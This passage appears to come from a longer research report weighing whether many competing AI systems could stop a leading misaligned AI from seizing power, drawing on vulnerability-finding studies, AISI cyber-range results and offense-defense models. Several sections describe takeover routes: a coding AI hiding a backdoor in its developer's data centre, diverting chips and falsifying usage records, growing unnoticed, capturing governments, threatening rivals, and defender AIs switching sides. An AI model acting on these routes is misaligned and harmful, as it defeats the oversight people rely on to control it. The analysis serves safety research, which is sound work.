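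He doesn't expect people to come through such a war unharmed. But a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose.

Buterin says the defences will protect more than a few enthusiasts only if the leader doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, can't disable every country's defences at once by hacking, and can't persuade people that they don't need any. He expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to use the best flaw-finding agents on their code before releasing it. He concedes that in the short run, an attacker with a superintelligent flaw-finder that nobody else had would find many flaws.

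Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, replied to Vitalik Buterin's criticism of the scenario in a forum thread (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, including a biological one, quickly enough. But he expected the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then. He also thought a six-month lead was probably too large to overcome, because the stronger AI might find a plan that the defenders had not considered, or sabotage their work.

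Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even during very rapid progress. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed manageable, given that physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would both take years to roll out. This is persuasive if the leader also has to build a lot. Suppose the leader needs three years to build a robot army, and the defenders need three years to prepare against it but start six months later. The defenders will have done five-sixths of the work when the army is ready. If the leader needs only six months to make and release a pathogen, the defenders will not have started. The same delay can therefore be harmless or disastrous depending on the plan,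 which the leader can choose.

A more basic problem is that the systems doing the defensive research may belong to the leader. Kokotajlo imagined a misaligned AI working openly on many defence projects while neglecting the few that could stop it. Davidson suggested that employees could ask human experts for the 50 most promising projects and look for good ideas that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubted that these omissions would convince enough people that the AI was hostile, because they would also have innocent explanations. His objection is weaker for defences that people can build and check without advanced AI, such as air filters, which a building manager can test.

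In the same thread, Yudkowsky again doubted that people would use a warning to prepare. He asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He also returned to Covid, which had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous or to invest massively in preventive defences. These examples suggest that governments and companies often fail to build feasible defences, rather than that defence is technically difficult. That failure would be enough to defeat Buterin's proposal.

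### How much warning defenders get

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to prepare for a dangerous AI ability an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have the ability, and ends when the ability becomes widely available. She says an ability that at first requires one of the world's best computing clusters often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore thinks permanent restrictions would be invasive and ineffective, and recommends using the buffer to prepare.

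Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of an ability by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can forecast the ability earlier by testing how much current models help people do dangerous tasks. During the buffer, governments could train infrastructure operators, encourage developers to put the best models into defensive tools, and stockpile protective equipment. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

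Open-weight models, which hackers can use, have recently lagged the frontier by four to seven months, several times the median repair time of 43 days. Defenders with early warning could complete many repairs in that interval, though some flaws would never be fixed. It would be far too short for a hospital that takes fifteen years to replace its scanners.

Toner warns that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly, and she is much less confident that it would work against takeover. One reason is that the leader can use an ability before it spreads, so the open-weight lag gives defenders no extra time against the leader. Their only time to prepare comes from predicting what the next system will be able to do and from any period when its developer can test it securely.

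Continuous progress helps defenders because today's best system gives a reasonable idea of what a slightly better one could do. But faster progress leaves them less time to prepare for the same improvement. If defenders would get a year's warning of a dangerous ability at the old pace, they would get about five weeks when progress is ten times faster. That would be too short for the fix in the earlier example, which took 4.2 months even after AI sped it up.

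*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider range of preparations. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI abilities without changing which abilities developers create or how widely those abilities spread. Society can make a harmful use harder to attempt, prevent an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. To protect infrastructure from attacks, for example, operators could detect intruders earlier and use AI to find and repair flaws. Hospitals could have backup power, and cities could practise restarting their electricity grids.

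Adaptation to stronger AI can be described as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it worked. Institutions can be slow to respond even to a known risk. Governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. Backup generators and rehearsals for restarting a power grid don't depend on knowing which AI will attack or which flaw it will use, so cities could begin both before the warning period starts. But someone would have to pay for them while the threat still looked hypothetical.

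## Finding software flaws: how large a lead defeats weaker defenders

Organisations can't install a fix until somebody has found the flaw and written the fix, so installing fixes quickly doesn't protect them from flaws that only the leader can find. Software security is the field where researchers can best measure how large a capability gap it takes to find such flaws, because they can give several models the same program or simulated network and check which ones find a real way in.

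A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the software's owner did not mean to allow, such as reading a hospital's patient records without a password. A bug that only misaligns the columns on a printed bill is not a vulnerability. Security researchers rate vulnerabilities from low to critical by how much damage an attacker could do with them and how easily. A patch is an update that fixes a vulnerability.

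### Few flaws or endless ones

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether software vulnerabilities are few or practically endless. Repairing 40 vulnerabilities removes most of what any attacker could use if the program has 50, but makes almost no difference if it has 50,000. With that many, the developers might do better to limit the damage from a break-in.

The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a program has. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. It has probably found about a fifth of all the flaws too, so the total is about 500. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate is 10,000. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and counting the marked fish in the next catch. For software, the estimate is usually too low, because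 both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

Two studies from 2017, when AI could do little of this work, measured how often a second party finds the same flaw. Researchers at RAND studied a privately held stock of unpublished flaws and found that outsiders discovered only a small share of them each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied reports of flaws in browsers and other popular software and found considerably more rediscovery. Both results could be right if rediscovery depends on how many people search a program and how well hidden its flaws are. AI may raise the rate, because two teams that use the same model will tend to notice the same flaws and miss the same ones.

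The apparent number of flaws also depends on who is looking. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the early-access programme for defenders. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model only about two months older. Some of the difference may be because Mozilla searched harder the second time. Even so, a search with one of February's best models had probably missed hundreds of flaws that April's best model could find.

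This doesn't show that the supply of flaws is endless. Mozilla could test whether it is running out by repeating the search with each new model. If it is, an even better model should find far fewer flaws in the repaired browser.

### The chance that one flaw survives

Suppose the leader can find *n* flaws in a target, and defenders independently find and fix each of them with probability *q*. They fix all of them with probability *q*^*n*, so at least one survives with probability

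1 − *q*^*n*.

With 20 flaws and a *q* of 95%, the chance that at least one survives is 64%. Good defenders also use several layers of security. To reach a power station's controls, for example, an attacker might have to get through the office network, a separate control network and the controls' own login system. The next table shows the chance that at least one flaw survives in a single layer, and the chance that this happens in all three layers if they are independent.

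| Flaws the leader can find in each layer | One layer, *q* = 95% | Three layers, *q* = 95% | One layer, *q* = 99% | Three layers, *q* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.2% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 25% |

Extra layers help a lot when each has few flaws, but hardly at all when each has many and defenders miss one in twenty. Defenders have to be good at both finding and fixing flaws. If they find 99% of the flaws but patch only 80% of those in time, they stop about 79% of all flaws (*q* ≈ 79%). With 20 flaws, there is then a 99% chance that at least one survives.

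An attacker with a 0.6% chance of getting into each organisation would still get into about six if it tried 1,000. That might be enough for a thief, who can rob any of them, but a takeover would probably depend on particular targets. If many organisations ran the same software, the successful attacks would also be clustered rather than random, because one surviving flaw could let the attacker into all of them at once.

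The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model. Defenders miss the hard flaws, which are also the ones that only the leader can see. If defenders always fix 19 of the 20 flaws and can never find the last, they still fix 95% of them, but the chance that a flaw survives is 100% instead of the 64% implied by independence.

Layers can fail together for the same reason. If defenders cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, and one target in five has such a flaw in all three layers, the attack works 20% of the time, more than thirty times the 0.6% in the table.

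### From a lead in time to a number of flaws

A variation on the model shows how long a lead the leader needs. Assume that defenders fix everything they can find, so only the leader's extra flaws remain. Let *k* be the average number of usable flaws in a layer that come within a model's reach each time its capability doubles. If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader has on average *kL*/*D* flaws to itself in each layer. If these are scattered at random, the chance that a layer has at least one is

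1 − e^(−*kL*/*D*).

With capability doubling every four months, the leader needs the following lead for an even chance of getting through.

| Usable flaws revealed by each doubling (*k*) | Lead needed, one layer | Lead needed, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| 1 | 2.8 months | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 28 months | 5 years |

If each doubling reveals three usable flaws, the recent typical lead of about three months between AI companies would be enough to get through three layers. If it reveals one flaw in every ten layers, no AI company has recently had a lead that was nearly long enough. The required lead therefore depends heavily on whether software has few flaws or endless ones.

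The Firefox example suggests that *k* can be high for a large, complicated program, but the count of 271 flaws doesn't measure *k* directly. Some of the flaws may have been minor, or useful to an attacker only in combination with others. Most programs are also much smaller than a browser, and fewer people have searched them for flaws.

### Do weaker models find the same flaws?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people tested whether other models could find the flaws it had found. Their results depended heavily on how much help they gave the models.

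In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test by his company AISLE, which sells AI-based security. AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models detected a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. But AISLE had already isolated the relevant code, and finding that code is a large part of the work when a program has millions of lines.

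The small models also raised many false alarms. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, noted that they gave warnings in all 18 cases with a flaw, but also in 12 of the 18 cases without one. At those rates, a search of 10,000 pieces of code, 100 of them flawed, would produce 100 correct warnings and 6,600 false ones.

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, gave models less help than AISLE did. It asked them to search the whole file that contained the flaw, and none found it. When it showed them only the right function, a short section of the file, they came closer, but none reliably identified the main problem. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, models find the flaw reliably if their instructions explain how it works, which Semgrep says AISLE's instructions did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum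 post comparing the two tests, says Semgrep's models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the failures were not limited to small models.

Both companies benefit from the conclusion that a good security product matters more than access to Mythos. Semgrep's result is more convincing because it favours Anthropic's model, which goes against Semgrep's interest. Its test is also closer to a defender's work, since defenders don't know in advance where the flaw is.

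AISLE has other evidence that a good system can make up for a weaker model. In one FreeBSD release cycle, it counted three vulnerabilities publicly credited to itself and three to Anthropic. It did not report whether any of them were the same flaw, so the count doesn't show that AISLE's system would have found what Mythos Preview found. If the flaws were all different, each defender would benefit from the other's work, but neither could be relied on to find what the other found.

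The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes Fort's broader argument that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will outdo one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. That is true of flaws that a weaker model has some chance of noticing. If its chance is 2% per attempt and the attempts are independent, 150 attempts find the flaw 95% of the time, provided that somebody can sort the real warnings from the false ones. If the chance is zero, extra attempts don't help. A leading model would look for flaws that weaker models have no chance of noticing, and it could also run a thousand copies of itself.

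Models of nearly equal strength do much better. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) pointed to AISI's results and stressed that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71% of AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview in 69%, and the slightly older GPT-5.4 in 52%. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence supports his claim for GPT-5.5 but not for much weaker models.

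### Findings and fixes

In 2026, finding vulnerabilities became much easier than fixing them. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities between April and July. Anthropic got this figure from a survey of a limited number of partners, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

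Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that about 91% were real and confirmed 62% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75.

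Anthropic's figures show that 14% of the flaws had been patched. If *q*, the chance that a given flaw is patched, were 14%, a leader that found two flaws in a project would have a 98% chance that at least one remained unpatched. But Anthropic released these figures early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more patches soon. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

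The later figures are not much better. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's analysis of Anthropic's public records, counts 37,966 findings by 2 November and only 217 fixes. In two months, findings had increased by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15.

Comparing the 217 fixes with the 37,966 suspected flaws makes the record look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard that the larger number includes every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, maintainers had received 4,866 reports that they had not yet fixed. Adding the 217 fixes implies that they had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Many of those reports were also unchecked, because some maintainers had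 asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so the official count of fixes may be incomplete.

Unchecked reports can waste a lot of maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 of them. Of the 34 that VulnCheck discusses, he rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. A system that finds every flaw is of limited use to defenders if people have to sort through three false reports for each real flaw.

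VulnCheck also pointed to more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates and took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic uses that label when a finding is the same bug as another of its own findings, so the duplicates show only that Claude found some flaws more than once.

Companies that can repair their own code do much better than volunteers. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. So *q* could be high for a browser and very low for a small library that thousands of other programs depend on. A leader looking for a way in would have reason to start with the library.

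Attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck tracked, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence about an AI that could find the flaws itself and keep them secret, though it is reasonable evidence about criminals in 2026, who had easier ways to break in and mostly lacked access to Mythos.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

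A single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a whole organisation. AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" tests a longer, 32-step attack. AISI built vulnerabilities into a simulated network and gave each model initial access to it. A run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
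| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The results for the later version and GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports three successes for GPT-5.5, though Digital Watch had earlier reported two. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole exercise on average later in the year.

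Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per run, their totals would differ by three or more in about a quarter of ten-run comparisons. The wider pattern is more informative, since small gains in reliability at each step add up over many steps, as in the earlier ten-step plan. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of individual steps to complete 30% of its runs, and at 98.4% to complete 60%.

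The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI began building harder tests.

One of these, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI announced in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

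Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. The network was small and lacked some recent patches. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

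In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only about two months later, succeeded every time. This suggests that the required lead may be small for some networks, but the test did not measure that lead, because AISI ran both attackers against the same fixed defences. To measure it, AISI would have to let GPT-5.6 Sol search the network for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders before GPT-6 Astra attacked.

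The models' abilities also improved unevenly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate evaluation from September, found that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a leader gets much better at breaking in but not at staying hidden, weaker systems could still help detect its intrusions after they can no longer match it at finding flaws.

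### What favours each side

Defenders have some advantages that partly make up for a weaker model. A developer has the program's human-readable source code, whereas an attacker may have only the finished program. The developer can also search each new version for flaws before release, as Buterin suggested, and can search for a long time because it has to examine only its own program. Having the source code is less of an advantage if the software is open-source, since attackers can read it too, or if the attacker's model is good at working out how a finished program behaves.

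An attacker needs to find only one gap in each layer of defence, while defenders have to find them all. Attackers also benefit from old, unmaintained systems, which may have no patch available. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

Developers can also remove whole classes of flaws without finding each one. Many serious vulnerabilities come from programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for them. Older languages such as C rely on the programmer to prevent this, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent it automatically in ordinary use. If a rewrite removed 14 of the 20 flaws in the earlier example, the chance that at least one survived would fall from 64% to 26% when *q* is 95%, and from 18% to 6% when *q* is 99%.

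More importantly, a rewrite also removes flaws of that class that only the leader could have found. But developers have written enormous amounts of code in the older languages, and a rewrite can introduce other kinds of mistakes. Much of the new code would also have to run on equipment that hospitals and power companies rarely replace.

In formal proof, a developer writes an exact description of what a program must and must not do, then proves mathematically that the program meets it. If the description, the proof and the assumptions about the hardware are right, even a far more capable attacker cannot make the program break those rules. Proofs have been too laborious for most software, but AI could reduce the work considerably.

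A small and fairly simple program can check a proof that is far too difficult for it to find. Defenders could therefore ask the leader to write both the software and the proof without having to trust it. They would have to trust it to do an ordinary search for flaws, because it might not report all the flaws it found. Even with a proof, defenders would still have to write the description of what the software should do, or check it very carefully, and it would cover only what they had thought to include. For example, a proof that a hospital's database releases records only to staff who have logged in offers no protection if the leader persuades a nurse to log in for it.

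## Whether a takeover has to overpower all the other systems

The fourth premise of the crowded-world argument is that an AI attempting a takeover has to overcome all the other systems together. This could be false if the AI can get around them, much as it could get past a hospital's defences by persuading a nurse to log in for it. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* quotes a list of possible routes to power from the philosopher Toby Ord, and several of them avoid a contest with all the other systems. For example, an AI might blackmail world leaders or promise them future power, or get people under its control to cripple the rest of humanity with weapons of mass destruction.

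### Control from within

In Kokotajlo's example of a takeover without a war, an AI gains control of a company, which then gains control of the American government. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he also suggests that one man could fairly easily have ended up ruling the whole world at some point in the twentieth century.

At each step, the AI faces only some of the people and systems that could oppose it. It first has to get past its developer's security staff and whatever weaker models they use to watch it. Rival companies' models could help with defence, but they run on those companies' own computers, and nobody has set them to monitor this AI.

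In what Shlegeris considers a typical first step, an AI that writes code for its developer hides a backdoor in a program used in the data centre where it runs, which gives it full control of every computer there. This is fairly easy compared with inventing a new weapon. If the AI can then hide what happens in the data centre from people, it can build up power through many small actions. Shlegeris accepts that it would still eventually need to be strong enough to defend the data centre and suppress human opposition.

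A reader thought Shlegeris's example was too narrow, because the AI could instead break into a server somewhere else or persuade a stranger to buy computing power for it. The reader also expected the most reckless developer to give its AI nearly full control of the data centre anyway.

Taking over a government is harder, because anyone who does so normally needs a lot of help. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A summary of it points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, a would-be ruler would need far fewer willing people. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three methods: turning existing armed forces against the government, building a private force that AI controls,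 or using AI to dismantle checks on an elected leader.

A coup by people could become an AI takeover. In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and cannot easily have other people keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team behind *AI 2027*, calls a chief executive becoming dictator "an all-too-plausible possibility".

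The main reply is that the captured company or government still faces all the others. In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader suggested that control of more than half of world output would probably be enough for a takeover by brute force. The reader meant this as an upper limit on the share needed, since persuasion or hacking might make a smaller share enough. An AI that controlled the US government would have about a quarter of world output, well short of that limit, and would face eight other nuclear-armed countries.

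It could try to capture those governments too, but each additional capture would give people another chance to discover the plan. If it had an 80% chance of capturing each of the nine nuclear powers unnoticed, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 13% chance of capturing all nine unnoticed.

This reply is convincing when the captured body is a single company, but weaker when it is the strongest state, because Christiano conceded that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Other governments might also fail to form a coalition against a captured state, since it could keep behaving much as it did before.

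Governments can make themselves harder to capture. Foresight Institute recommends following the US Constitution, which gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against one another. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the army, tax authority and courts use models from different companies, an AI would not gain control of the state just by controlling one of those companies.

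### Weapons that are easier to use than to stop

A weaker party can sometimes force concessions from a much stronger one by threatening it. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion with only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics research, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, and the government could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people seeking revenge would destroy many cities, even though the police and the army would vastly outnumber them.

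Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing people and cooperating. He considers this an open question. If he is right, an AI with such a weapon could threaten fifty rivals without being stronger than any of them.

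Bostrom also describes a world in which attacking first is safe. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could expect some of their nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack, partly because submarines were so hard to find. If tracking them had been easy, whichever side struck first might have escaped serious damage. An AI that could disable its rivals' data centres before they reacted would likewise never have to face their combined strength. But the AI's rivals might also strike first. Foresight Institute points out that countries have a reason to attack a rival they expect to take over the world soon, even if they are wrong about what it can do.

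Whether attack is easier than defence depends partly on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defenders find *D*, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

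*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws for an attacker that finds equally many | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

More searching by both sides helps an attacker, even a weak one, until the defenders have found about half of the flaws. After that, it helps the defenders. If each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort, an attacker facing defenders who find five flaws needs only two-fifths of their effort to expect one usable flaw.

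Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate its troops at a weak point in a thinly held border, but no weak points remain once the defender has enough troops everywhere. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

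Higher spending on both sides should eventually favour defenders if they can cover every route and full coverage reliably stops an attack. Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, since an interceptor can always miss. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. The number that get through rises from 4 out of 100 to 40 out of 1,000, so the damage grows as both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders might be able to fill the air around a target with enough drones to stop a swarm, but are far from certain.

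AI could greatly increase the effort on both sides, so attackers may benefit before defenders do. The danger in the period in between depends on how close defenders come to full coverage before a hostile AI makes its attempt. Defenders never reach the bottom row of the table if only the leader can find one of the ten flaws.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more optimistic, partly because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This is a good objection, since a country with no hope of defending itself might surrender at once, with few deaths. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to earlier predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. Even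 if the balance usually recovers, a temporary advantage could be enough for a takeover, which people cannot reverse.

### Destroying the world and ruling it

An AI that could destroy civilisation would not necessarily be able to rule it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not govern the world. A threat of mass destruction might stop people from switching an AI off, because they would only have to leave it alone. To rule, the AI would need people to obey it in thousands of matters, such as taxes, factory schedules and the appointment of generals, and few people would believe that it would destroy civilisation over any one of them.

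An AI that depends on human industry would also harm itself by carrying out the threat. It needs people to run power stations, repair cooling systems and make new chips. If the power failed and its data centre had two days of fuel for the backup generators, it would shut down on the third day.

This protection weakens as robots replace workers. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after it has built a robot economy that can support it. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little to lose, so it might be willing to carry out a threat even if doing so would destroy it. Some weapons might disarm people without ruining the industry the AI needs. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a paper about AI and national security, mentions advanced drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons as possible means of military dominance.

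### Growing where nobody looks

An AI too weak to win might wait and gather resources. It could rent computers under a false name, earn money online and pay people who did not know they were working for an AI. The other systems could not resist an attempt they had not noticed.

But large-scale growth leaves traces. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A thousand chips would cost $30 million and might fit unnoticed in a rented building. A hundred thousand would cost $3 billion and use 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. The seller, the bank, the landlord and the power company would all have records.

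The AI would also have to grow faster than everyone else. A thousand chips would have been about 0.006% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If the AI doubled its stock every six months while the world's stock tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the AI would take nearly eighteen years to reach 1% of the world's total. Better software could make its chips more productive, but the AI would gain on its rivals only if its software improved faster than theirs.

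Traces help only if somebody looks for them and acts on what they find. Epoch AI could estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China through 2025, but the estimate did not stop the shipments.

An AI may find it easiest to hide inside its developer's own data centre. At a company with a million chips, an AI with the kind of backdoor that Shlegeris describes could divert 1% of them and have 10,000 without buying any. The electricity bill need not change, because the chips were already running. To notice the diversion, the company would need records that the AI could not alter. A profitable AI might not have to hide, since its owners could keep giving it more chips.

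### One data centre or fifty developers

The same AI is three months ahead of the next-best model in two hypothetical worlds. If capability doubles every four months, that lead makes it about 1.7 times as capable. In the first world, one data centre holds all the chips that can run advanced AI. In the second, fifty developers have equal shares of the same number of chips, and forty-nine of them have models three months behind the leader's.

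The two worlds differ most in how much the AI gains by capturing chips. In the first world, a backdoor in one building gives the AI every advanced chip, including those running the older model that was supposed to monitor it. In the second, the same backdoor gives it 2% of the chips. Even if it got 1.7 times as much work from each chip, it could do only about 3.5% as much AI work as the other developers combined.

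This advantage depends on the developers having different defences. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of breaking into any one of fifty data centres. If their defences are independent, its chance of capturing even half is practically zero. But if all fifty use the same flawed management software, it may have a 10% chance of capturing them all.

Having fifty developers helps much less against threats. A weapon that nobody can stop does the same damage in either world. The forty-nine other developers could check whether the threat was real and search for a countermeasure, whereas people in the first world would have only the older model, which the AI might already control. But within about three months, all fifty developers might have a model that could make the weapon. If each developer had a 1% chance per year of an AI or a person using it, the yearly chance that somebody used it would be about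 40%, compared with 1% for a single developer. Using the weapon could devastate the world without leaving any AI in charge.

Secret growth is easier to detect in the second world if the AI has to get chips from another company, because that company keeps its own records. But the AI also has more suppliers to choose from, and it needs only one that does little to check its customers. In the first world, the AI has nowhere else to grow, but if it controls the building, it already has all the chips and may be able to falsify the only records of their use.

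The AI depends on human workers just as much in both worlds and can find the same hidden flaws. In the first world, people could at least stop it by cutting the power to one building, if they realised in time that they should. In the second, a government that bought all its AI from the leading developer would give up most of the protection the other forty-nine could have provided.

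## Whether the weaker systems would resist or join in

The fifth premise of the crowded-world argument is that the other developers' systems will keep working for their users when the leader attacks, which they must do to protect people. The premise can hold even if some of these systems are not well aligned. A system with strange goals can still be a useful defender if it keeps reporting intruders because it expects its owner to replace it otherwise. But enough systems have to keep defending their users throughout the attack, even when the leader seems likely to win.

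The number of defenders needed depends on the task. One system that notices the attack might be enough to raise the alarm, if people believe it. Outworking the leader takes many more. Twenty defenders that each do one unit of work would do twenty units together, if their labour adds up fully.

| What the twenty defenders do | Work the leader must do to match those that resist |
|---|---|
| All 20 resist | 20 |
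| 15 resist and 5 stand aside | 15 |
| 15 resist and 5 help the leader | 10 |
| 11 resist and 9 help the leader | 2 |

A defender that changes sides does twice as much damage as one that stops working, because the leader also gains its labour. If some defenders stand aside and the leader wins, the takeover is still unilateral, and the crowded-world argument has failed. If they help the leader, the takeover is not unilateral, so the argument's conclusion could be true even though people had lost control.

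### Systems with the same faults

Defending AI systems that share a fault can fail together without communicating. Developers train their models with similar methods and on much of the same text, and many products run on the same few models.

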